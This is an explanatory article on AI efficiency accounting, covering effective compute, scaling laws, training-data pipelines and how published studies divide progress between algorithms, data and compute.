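# Where the boundary lies between algorithms, data and compute in AI efficiency accounting

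## Effective compute and the inputs to training

Efficiency accounting in AI tries to measure and explain the decline over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. By most estimates, this requirement falls several-fold each year. Better algorithms account for some of the reduction and better training data for some, but researchers disagree about how to classify certain improvements between the two. Most studies report the whole reduction as "algorithmic progress". Forecasters use that figure to estimate how fast AI systems will improve and how soon smaller companies will be able to train models that only the largest can train now.

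Suppose a team that trains language models on web text writes a filter to discard adverts and garbled pages. When it trains the same model in the same way on the remaining pages, it reaches its old test score with half the compute. This gain could be counted as algorithmic, because the filter is a program, or as a gain in data, because the training method is unchanged and the text is better. A forecaster might say only that the team now gets twice the "effective compute" from any budget, which is true in either case, without classifying the gain.

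### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense transformer, the common language-model design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, researchers estimate it as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from a count by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, needs about twice as many, 4N. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training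 tokens, therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, and it covers the training run alone. Any computation the developers spent on preparing the text comes on top.

How much performance this computation buys is the subject of scaling laws. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one equation to the results:

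L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are positive fitted constants, and the exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

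Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and re-estimated the constants as E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible, 0.08 comes from the model's limited size and just under 0.08 from its limited data. The last two terms are nearly equal, which suggests that the developers divided their budget well between parameters and tokens. Under the corrected law, the best division is around 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model to be cheap to run make it smaller and train it for longer.

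The equation is still widely used. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found it accurate in the middle of the range but off by up to several percent where model size and data are badly out of proportion. The paper corrects this error by raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power before adding E.

D is only a count of tokens, so a trillion tokens of textbooks and a trillion tokens of spam enter the equation as the same number. Any difference between them has to show up in the constants, which hold for one body of text. Kaplan and colleagues tied the constants in their own, earlier law to the web corpus they had trained on. Some later authors add a quality factor to D, but the standard form has none.

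### Compute-equivalent gain

An improvement in method or data lowers the loss or raises a test score, and gains measured in such different units are hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting them all into compute. Their method compares two models trained with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without, and estimates the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the improved model's performance. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, which laboratories often call a compute multiplier.

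Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10^23, a gain of 3. Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the training compute used, so the new run has an effective compute of 3 × 10^23, the same as the old run. If the team uses all 3 × 10^23 FLOP on the new method, its effective compute is 9 × 10^23. By the same calculation, the filtering team has a gain of 2. Forecasters like the unit because it measures added compute and better methods on one scale. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post by Redwood Research, uses it to express a guess of about six orders of magnitude of progress in a single year, once AI systems do the research.

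The size of a gain depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a language model on a carefully cleaned scientific dataset was equivalent to using about 5 times the compute on science and engineering benchmarks, and more than 67 times on mathematics benchmarks. The gain may also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines it as a function f(C), such that training the new way with compute C/f(C) matches training the old way with compute C. One can quote a single number without stating the size of the run only if f is constant.

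Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, is a real counterpart to the filtering team. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) filtered a large web corpus for educational pages. A model with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on those pages, scored 33.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, after 38 billion tokens. It took 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next-best open corpus for this test, to bring a model of the same size to a similar score. Under 6ND, the compute ratio for models of equal size is the same as the token ratio, so the gain is about 8. This gain was measured at a very low level of performance (guessing gives 25%), and it does not extend to every measure. The model trained on the unfiltered corpus was generally better at predicting ordinary web text and forum posts, so the filter's gain on that measure was below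 1.

Loss is a poor measure for comparing models trained on different corpora. A model does best on text that resembles its training data, so the choice of evaluation text can decide which corpus looks better. The September 2026 essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trained models on corpora from different years and compared them on ten question-answering benchmarks instead, although this gave noisier results.

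### How training data is made

Filtering is one step in a longer process that starts with collecting the text. Open corpora draw mostly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been running since 2007, while OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. The Allen Institute for AI, whose report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a whole pipeline, added its own crawl, which collected 238 million academic PDFs.

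Engineers have to extract running text from the code and layouts of crawled web pages. Penedo and colleagues trained the same model on text from the same source, and it performed clearly better when they extracted the text from the raw pages again instead of using the text files that Common Crawl supplies. PDFs and scans need a model that can read a page, so extraction now also uses graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters of GPUs transcribing documents. Extraction requires modest resources. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) puts the cost of processing a large collection of historical newspapers at about $25,000 on rented machines, with text recognition taking roughly half the time. *SWEb* (2024), which presents a corpus of Scandinavian web pages, reports spending 20,000 GPU-hours on extraction and calls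 this negligible compared with the compute needed to train a model on the result.

Filtering comes next, and it removes most of what the crawlers found. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules about length, language, symbols and repetition cut them to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A filtering classifier, a small model that scores documents for quality, then sorted the remainder. Penedo and colleagues, the FineWeb team, built their classifier by having a large language model, Llama 3, grade 460,000 pages for educational value, then training a much smaller model to imitate the grades. Running the small model over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU-hours. By comparison, at the training speed given in *Olmo 3*, one pass of its 7-billion-parameter model over its 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 214,000 GPU-hours. Working out which filtering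 methods were best took more compute than applying them. The FineWeb team used about 80,000 GPU-hours on more than 70 test models to compare versions of the data.

Developers then choose a data mixture, the proportions in which web pages, code, mathematics and other sources enter training. The Olmo 3 team trained swarms of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens of a different random mixture per model. They then fitted a regression from mixture to performance and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. By the 6ND estimate, each tiny run uses 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP, so a hundred of them use about a twenty-thousandth of the compute of the final 32-billion-parameter run. The procedure raised mathematical web pages from 34 billion tokens in the pool to 152 billion in training, so the model saw many of them several times.

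Most of the cost of labelling is wages for people who write example answers, rank a model's outputs or check its solutions, often through specialist contractors. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, cites revenue of over $1 billion at one such contractor, Surge AI, and billions of dollars of spending on data by OpenAI and Anthropic. That spending includes training environments, which are tasks that a model practises by trial and error, with a check for whether it has succeeded.

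Developers can also have a model write or rewrite the text, and then the main input is the compute used to run that model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason this can help. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, a model that had seen a piece of knowledge 100 times in identical words often could not answer a question about it, but a model trained on the same knowledge in varied forms could.

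### Quantity, quality and data efficiency

People discussing this pipeline easily confuse using more data, using better data, and learning more from the same data.

Data quantity is the number of tokens or examples a model trains on. Hoffmann and colleagues increased it from the 300 billion tokens used for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, to 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters. The two runs used about the same compute, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

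Data quality is how much a token of one corpus improves a stated measure of performance compared with a token of a reference corpus, so it always depends on the measure and the corpora compared. *Physics of Language Models* cites an Nvidia comparison in which models with 8 billion parameters were each trained for a trillion tokens on one of three filtered web corpora. Their average scores on ten tasks were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. The lowest score was for FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web text that had outperformed every other open corpus its makers tested in 2024.

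Data efficiency, or how much a model learns from a fixed set of data, is a property of the training method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) finds that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Part of the fall came from using less compute to process each image, and the rest came from methods that needed fewer passes over the same images.

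Better data and a more data-efficient method both let a model reach a given score with fewer tokens. To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter has to keep the corpus fixed and change the method, or the reverse. This matters because scores across Nvidia's three corpora differ by up to seven points, which is more than the gain from the new architectural component that *Physics of Language Models* was written to test.

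### Progress as a residual

Few developers publish enough about their data for anyone to make that separation afterwards. Researchers who want a long-run rate of progress have to work with what is on record, and for most models that is a score, a date, a parameter count and a token count. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected these four facts for 231 models. They then put time into the scaling law by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow from year to year:

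N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the fitted growth rates. If a model from 2022 predicts text better than a model from 2018 with the same N and D, the equation can attribute the difference only to these two rates. A better optimiser raises them, but so does a better spam filter or a corpus with more useful pages. Adding the two rates, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

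A quantity of this kind is a residual, the improvement left over after accounting for the measured inputs. Economists calculate productivity growth in much the same way, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output growth, and they have long known that errors in measuring inputs end up in the residual. In AI, the main unmeasured input is the content of the training data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) acknowledges that its compute-equivalent gains cannot account for differences in training data between models. Some compute can also go unmeasured. If a developer uses compute to write or sort text and the analyst counts only 6ND for the final run, the run looks more efficient than the whole project was.

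Splitting the residual into more parts does not by itself isolate the contribution of data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides benchmark gains among scale, progress shared across the industry, firm-specific advantages and effects of individual models. In one of its comparisons, the score rises only from 16.6% to 18.0% while training compute falls about fiftyfold, and shared progress and firm-specific advantages get roughly equal credit. A good public corpus would count there as shared progress and a good private one as a firm-specific advantage, because data has no category of its own.

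Measuring the missing input, or holding it fixed, does change the estimate. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* holds both data and model size fixed and puts algorithmic progress at around 1.6× a year, against roughly 3× a year in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The two studies differ in more than their treatment of data, so the gap between them doesn't measure data's share. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes closer to measuring that share, at least for small models. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from a 2019 corpus to a 2025 corpus was worth 12.0 times the compute, and moving from a 2019 to a 2025 model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings, without the corpus) was worth 3.7 times. An analyst with only the compute and the scores would have had a single figure for both gains and, by custom, would have called it algorithmic progress. Ho, a joint first author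 of the 2024 study, now thinks that name is probably a misnomer and writes of "software progress", meaning algorithms and data together.

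## What published efficiency studies count as algorithmic progress

Researchers used "algorithmic progress" for several different quantities in the six years before Ho changed the term. Their studies differ mainly in how they treat the training data. Some kept the examples fixed, while others let them change and recorded only their number.

### Image classifiers

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI name three factors behind advances in AI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*: algorithmic innovation, data and compute. They wanted to measure the first on its own, so they compared later designs with AlexNet, a network trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. They trained each design on the same photographs, using open-source code, and counted the operations it needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% "top-5" accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is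 the share of test images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

The count multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the training set) and by the number of epochs. Every network trained on the same photographs, so a larger or cleaner dataset could not contribute to the 44-fold fall. Hernandez and Brown counted learning more from each pass as algorithmic progress. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 network that set the record, matched AlexNet after 4 epochs instead of 90, about 22 times fewer, and used half as many operations in each, which together give the 44-fold fall. Other networks improved on either epochs or operations per epoch but did worse on the other. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times as many operations per epoch, so its overall gain was only 4.3-fold.

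The result depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and ending the count there would have made EfficientNet's gain 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also found that a smoother schedule for reducing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy. The 44-fold figure also covers only the final training run, so it excludes the compute used in the automated architecture search that produced EfficientNet.

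Data entered the accounting again when the same researchers estimated effective compute. The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012. Multiplying this by 25, the efficiency gain that networks had reached by 2018, gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They interpreted this figure by imagining a 2012 model scaled up until it matched the models of 2018. Such a run would have more compute, more parameters, some tuning and "the additional data required to avoid overfitting", which would keep the bigger network from memorising its examples. They treated the extra data as part of scaling up compute and did not assign it a separate share of the increase.

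Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, gave the number of examples a share. They collected the published results of about a hundred image classifiers, some of which had trained on more images than AlexNet, and fitted these equations to them:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (Year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (Year − 2012) + β_data × log(images)

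P is the share of ImageNet test images that a model labels correctly on its first guess. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P is the product of two such numbers, so a model that is short of either compute or images does badly however much it has of the other. The two yearly terms represent algorithmic progress. A positive α_year means newer methods get more out of the same compute, which Erdil and Besiroglu call compute-augmenting progress. A positive β_year means newer methods get more out of the same number of images, which they call data-augmenting progress.

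"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" found that the coefficient for compute-augmenting progress, α_year, was clearly positive, while the coefficient for data-augmenting progress, β_year, was too small to distinguish from zero. Compute-augmenting progress halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. It explained between four and eleven times as much of the improvement in accuracy as data-augmenting progress did.

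When Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit for the improvement from one model to another, each factor's share depended on the order in which they changed the factors. They therefore averaged over every order, a method known as Shapley values. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, which trained on the same number of images, algorithms got 65% of the credit and compute 35%. Between AlexNet and the much larger ViT-e, algorithms got 42%, compute 44% and additional images 15%. Epoch AI, the institute where both researchers worked, summarizes the results for the whole set of models as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

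That 10% covers only the quantity of data. If labels improved over the years, the benefit would appear in one of the yearly terms and count as algorithmic progress. The older study separates data quality from algorithmic progress more cleanly because it never changed the images.

The two studies also use "data" in different senses. Hernandez and Brown called EfficientNet's 22-fold saving in epochs "data efficiency". In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, data means the number of distinct images, and extra passes over them add to compute, so a saving in epochs would count as compute-augmenting. Their finding that progress mostly saves compute is compatible with EfficientNet's saving, although their study did not include EfficientNet because it left out models designed by architecture search.

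Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving time of nine months, against Hernandez and Brown's sixteen. They attribute much of the difference to the choice of target, and none of it comes from the treatment of data. An old method can reach an easy target with modest extra compute, but it may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, if it can get there at all. When Erdil and Besiroglu applied a fixed-target method themselves, the halving time was 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%.

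### Language models

Image classification researchers all trained on ImageNet for a decade, but language model developers kept collecting new text, so the training corpus also varied between published models. Ho and colleagues (2024) kept the test fixed instead. They used scores on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older set of mostly newspaper text, because researchers had reported results on both for many years.

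Ho and colleagues include data quantity as a measured input in their model, so training on more tokens counts as scaling. The model has no term for data quality, and they list as a limitation that their headline figure therefore covers better data as well as better algorithms. By the same logic, the figure covers any benefit from synthetic text, since the model would treat synthetic tokens like any others. They deliberately excluded post-training improvements, such as better fine-tuning or prompting, which developers apply after the main training run.

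Ho and colleagues' own breakdown suggests roughly how much of their estimate this ambiguity affects. They attributed 81% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, to larger models and datasets, 16.8% to more efficient use of data and 2.1% to more efficient use of parameters. Nearly nine-tenths of what they called algorithmic progress therefore came from the data-efficiency term, which also includes gains from better text. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this split weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the credit to parameters. The overall rate was more stable.

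That rate is a little under 3× a year, and the 95% interval for the time it takes compute requirements to halve is 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000× gain that other papers often cite. Ho and colleagues warned that this was an extrapolation and that no comparison within their dataset showed a gain of even 10,000×.

The design also has a weakness unrelated to data. It assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods and text at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false. According to the essay for Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill showed in a critique that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

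*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, revised in 2026, applies the early image study's approach to text. The researchers varied the architecture, optimiser and training settings, but trained every model on C4, a cleaned-up sample of Common Crawl, with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). They then compared losses on text held back from C4. As they acknowledge, these experiments do not measure the effects of data quality, synthetic data or post-training.

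The paper defines "training algorithms" much more broadly than its experiments cover. In a note, the researchers write that the term includes "everything except compute", such as architecture, optimisers and the balance between data and parameters. Read literally, this would count a new corpus as an algorithm. When they add up historical gains, they treat data differently, listing it as a separate improvement worth up to 3× and leaving it out of the main total because the estimate is too uncertain. That estimate comes from a 2024 paper comparing web corpora, which reported a tenfold gain for its own corpus but found most of the older ones within a factor of three of each other.

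The paper's main total is 3,360× for 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1× a year, most of it extrapolated from small training runs. A separate total for very small models, unlike the main one, includes data. The researchers multiply a measured gain of 7.9 by estimates from other papers: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (in which each token passes through only part of the model), 3 for datasets and 1.6 for tokenizers. This gives about 76, or about 25 without the dataset term.

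Data selection is only one possible cause of the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360× and 22,000×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also lists tokenizers, many small innovations and error in its own extrapolation. That error alone could account for the whole gap, because the total depends on how much faster one architecture improves with compute than another. Changing that difference by 25% either way moves the total between 485× and 35,860×. The 3,360× and 22,000× figures also cover different periods, since Ho and colleagues' estimate starts in 2014.

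The two papers also treat data quantity differently. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts Chinchilla's shift to more tokens and fewer parameters as a 3.7× algorithmic gain, because developers had found a better rule for dividing compute between the two. Ho and colleagues also describe the new rule as an innovation, worth 2× to 4×. But their statistical model measures parameters and tokens as separate inputs, so its scaling law already predicts that Chinchilla will outperform Gopher, without a rise in the yearly rate of progress. Their total therefore mostly excludes this gain, yet it is still larger than the newer paper's total, which includes it.

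### Benchmarks, working time and "software progress"

Loss on a fixed text says little about whether a model can write a program or solve a mathematics problem. Benchmarks test this more directly, but models soon reach the top of any single one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the problem by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, and fitted both on a common scale. They then related capability to training compute:

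capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is everything else that makes one model better than another at the same compute. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, assuming that models within each generation differed only in scale and shared a training recipe, which they define as "algorithms and data". The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

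The paper calls this algorithmic progress and refers to b as a model's "algorithmic quality". But Ho and colleagues kept data constant only within each generation of Llama, to estimate k, so a better corpus in a later model from any company raises b just as a better optimiser does. More tokens mean more training compute, so data quantity counts as scaling instead. They dropped distilled models from the calculation because part of the compute behind such a model went into its teacher. They mention that large amounts of synthetic data can cause the same problem, but they describe excluding only distilled models. Other models trained partly on synthetic text could remain, with the benefit counted in b.

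Post-training is partly included. The benchmark scores come from finished models, including reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Few companies publish how much compute post-training takes. When the record includes the higher score but not the compute behind it, the difference is counted in b and makes progress look faster.

The 6× estimate is also very uncertain, mainly because of k. The annual gain is 5× using the value of k from the first Llama generation, 4× using the second, and 20× using Llama 3.1. Across the three, the confidence intervals run from 1× to 50×. The central estimate also rose from 6× to 9× when Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones.

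*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) applies the same kind of subtraction to people's work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers carried out professional tasks, such as revising a report or analysing test results. Each worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models, assigned at random. Tasks took about 8.3% less time for each year by which a model was newer, and about 6% less for each tenfold increase in a model's training compute. Compute had grown about sixfold a year, which by this estimate accounts for 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points.

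Merali labels the remaining 3.5 points algorithmic progress and calls them "effectively the Solow residual of AI production", after economists' term for the residual in growth accounts. The description is apt because the remainder includes architecture, training procedures, better data, post-training and users' learning. The paper's abstract puts the remainder at 44% of the total, but the published numbers work out to 42%, which is also the figure in the closing discussion.

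The remainder can be converted into compute, though the paper does not do this. If a tenfold increase in compute saves 6.08% of working time, saving 3.5% takes an increase of 10^(3.5/6.08), or about 3.8×. This figure is within the range of the other annual rates, but it is weak evidence because the estimated effect of compute was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). If the true effect is smaller, both the remainder and its compute equivalent are larger.

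In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho stopped presenting such figures as a measure of algorithms and used the word "software" instead. His two examples of a software innovation are rotary embeddings, a method for representing the order of words, and the filtering of training data. He changed the term partly because the implied gains were so large. At 10× a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. Ho did not think their designs were different enough to explain that, and concluded that much of it probably came from better data and from methods whose benefit grows with scale.

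Ho's best guess is a gain of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The guess is meant to cover post-training and to count the compute spent on it. The published estimates he collected mostly describe pre-training, and their error bars range from 1.1× to 300× a year. They include a median of 16× from Aaron Scher and a figure of 3× from Whitfill and two co-authors, both from 2025. Ho also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU test. That implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. The comparison holds only compute constant, so "software" is a fair name for everything else that changed between the two models.

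Most of the available numbers for post-training are single gains, not annual rates. Ho's collection lists gains of 5× to 30× for individual techniques, taken from Davidson and colleagues, and roughly 10× for the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. These gains cannot be compared with a rate of 3× a year until someone estimates how often they occur.

### How laboratories use the terms

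Companies that train the largest models know what is in their own data, but their public statements seldom separate the effect of data from other efficiency gains. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the term "compute multiplier" in a January 2025 essay, reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He described the gain as a lower monetary cost for the same performance. His examples are improvements to the architecture and ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware.

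DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models calls for more chip sanctions* quotes Amodei as saying that the cost curve has historically fallen by about 4× a year. He argued that, given this rate, DeepSeek-V3, a cheaply trained Chinese model, was no surprise. A model as good as the leading American ones would be expected to cost three to four times less after a year. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would still be on trend.

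Costs can fall much faster than operation counts. In a public contest described in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to the accuracy of ResNet-50 from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. By the paper's count, the number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen by a factor of only 10. Faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips all lower the cost without changing the number of operations. A trend in dollars is therefore not a direct check on a trend in FLOP, even when both are about 3× or 4× a year.

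Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also used "effective compute", which it defined as a measure, based on scaling trends, that includes both FLOP and algorithmic improvements. A fourfold increase was one of the triggers for a full assessment of a new model's dangerous capabilities. Such a measure also reflects better data, so "algorithmic improvements" must in practice have included it. This wide meaning is right for a safety policy, because a more capable model needs testing whatever made it more capable. Ho notes in an essay for Epoch AI that the policy also put progress in post-training at 3× a year, which Anthropic called an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for.

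Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is now structured around risk reports and a safety roadmap. In an April note on an earlier revision, Anthropic described its threshold for AI systems that do AI research in terms of doubling the rate of progress. The 2025 definition is best read as a record of how the company used the term at that time.

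### Which rates can be compared

The table gives doubling and halving times as annual factors. "In the rate" means that a benefit from that source raises the published rate of progress.

| Source | What stayed fixed | Data quantity | Data quality and synthetic data | Post-training | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2012–2019 | Training images and target accuracy | Fixed | Fixed | Does not arise | 44× in all, about 1.7× a year |
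| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Test images | Separate input | In the rate | Does not arise | About 2.5× a year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Test text | Separate input | In the rate | Left out | About 2.8× a year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Recipe within each Llama generation | Part of compute | In the rate, without distilled models | Partly in the rate | About 6× a year |
| Merali, 2025 | Set of tasks | Part of compute | In the remainder | In the remainder | 42–44% of the yearly time saving |
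| Epoch AI (Ho's essay), 2026 | Capability | Part of compute | In the rate, by definition | In the rate | Best guess 10× a year |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2026 revision | Corpus and tokenizer | Better balance with parameters counts as progress | Left out of the main total | Left out | About 2.1× a year |
| Amodei, as quoted by DatacenterDynamics, 2025 | Performance | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Cost falls about 4× a year |
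| Anthropic, policy of 2025 | Scaling trend | Part of FLOP | In effective compute, in practice | In effective compute | Informal 3× a year for post-training alone |

The two studies that kept the corpus fixed are the most comparable. Their rates of 1.7× and 2.1× a year both describe better methods alone, one for images and the other for text. The 1.6× from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which also held data fixed, belongs with them. Ho and colleagues' 2.8× and 6× are comparable as estimates of algorithms and data together, although the second uses benchmarks instead of loss and includes some gains from post-training. Ho's 10× has the widest coverage, but it is a judgement formed after reading the other estimates, so it doesn't independently support them. Dividing a rate from one group by a rate from the other does not give the contribution of data. For language models, 2.8 divided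 by 2.1 suggests that better data added about 1.3× a year, but the two studies disagree about whether Chinchilla's extra tokens were progress or scaling, and the uncertainty in either rate is larger than the difference between them.

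## Tests for telling an algorithm from a data input

Ho's estimate of 10× a year can cover algorithms and data together because it measures only the compute they save. Other researchers want a separate term for data, or an even finer division, and some doubt that anyone can separate algorithms from data.

### How many terms to use

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's case for two terms, compute and software, follows from the definition of effective compute. Rotary embeddings and a good data filter both let a model reach a given capability with less compute, so Ho counts both as software.

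*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a single coefficient for algorithmic and data progress in its model of how developers with small budgets might catch up with the leaders. The coefficient is a constant multiplier on pretraining compute. The paper assumes that every developer benefits from this progress, which it acknowledges is a simplification. Because the model combines the two kinds of progress, it cannot represent published methods spreading quickly while private corpora stay private.

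Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 for treating compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms. According to the Epoch AI essay, his evidence is that laboratories have put great effort into replacing raw web text with heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Ho calls this the best argument he knows for the view that most software progress came from data, so he and Millidge largely agree about the history but differ over the accounting. Millidge objects that the name "algorithmic progress" is misleading about what drove the improvement. A forecaster who takes the name literally will study the supply of research ideas and may overlook how much good text remains or what it costs.

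The same confusion can affect a formal model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how AI systems might speed up AI research. In an extended version, data is a separate input. Research produces better algorithms, while economic output leads to more data. They consider whether a shortage of good data could hold capabilities back, and as evidence against this they cite the finding of Ho's 2024 study that most progress was "data-augmenting". But the data-augmenting part of the 2024 estimate also includes gains from better text. If better text caused the progress, the finding doesn't show that the supply of good text will last.

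A separate data term also requires a narrower definition of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues use the usual compute-based definition, and the growth rates they list for algorithmic efficiency include Ho's 10×, which covers improvements in data. Their own calibration has no data term, so it counts nothing twice. A modeller who combined the 10× with a term for improving data would count those improvements twice.

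A report can list compute, algorithms and data as separate inputs without measuring them separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names all three as inputs to progress and says that both the amount and the quality of data matter. Its figure for data, about 2.5× a year, measures growth in the size of training sets. Its figure for algorithmic efficiency, 2× to 6× a year, matches the 95% interval in Ho's 2024 study, which includes the effect of better data. The report gives no separate figure for data quality, which is probably included in the one for algorithms.

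In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes (2026) sorts improvements into five categories because he expects them to behave differently over time. The first is changes to the core learning algorithm, such as new architectures and optimisers. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that these have yielded less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. The second is techniques that let models handle long inputs, whose effect he cannot quantify. The third is tuning for particular hardware, which takes constant work but can yield only limited gains. The fourth is data-related improvements. The fifth includes changes such as learning from human feedback or processing images, which he does not think can be measured as efficiency gains. Byrnes writes that he is no expert on the subject and wrote the post quickly.

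Byrnes tries out the categories on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, released seven years earlier, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2, a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and measured none of them. A two-term account would keep the 6× for hardware and combine the rest into 100× for software. Calling that 100× "algorithmic" would hide the contribution of better data, the largest of his four factors.

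One reader of the post objected to the last category, arguing that the benefit does have a compute equivalent because a small model trained with human feedback, or with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, can match a larger model that has had neither. The reader also doubted that algorithms and data can be separated in such cases. A collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers was of little use for reinforcement learning until someone developed a training method that could exploit it, and the method needs problems to work on. The question of which caused more of the progress may then have no answer.

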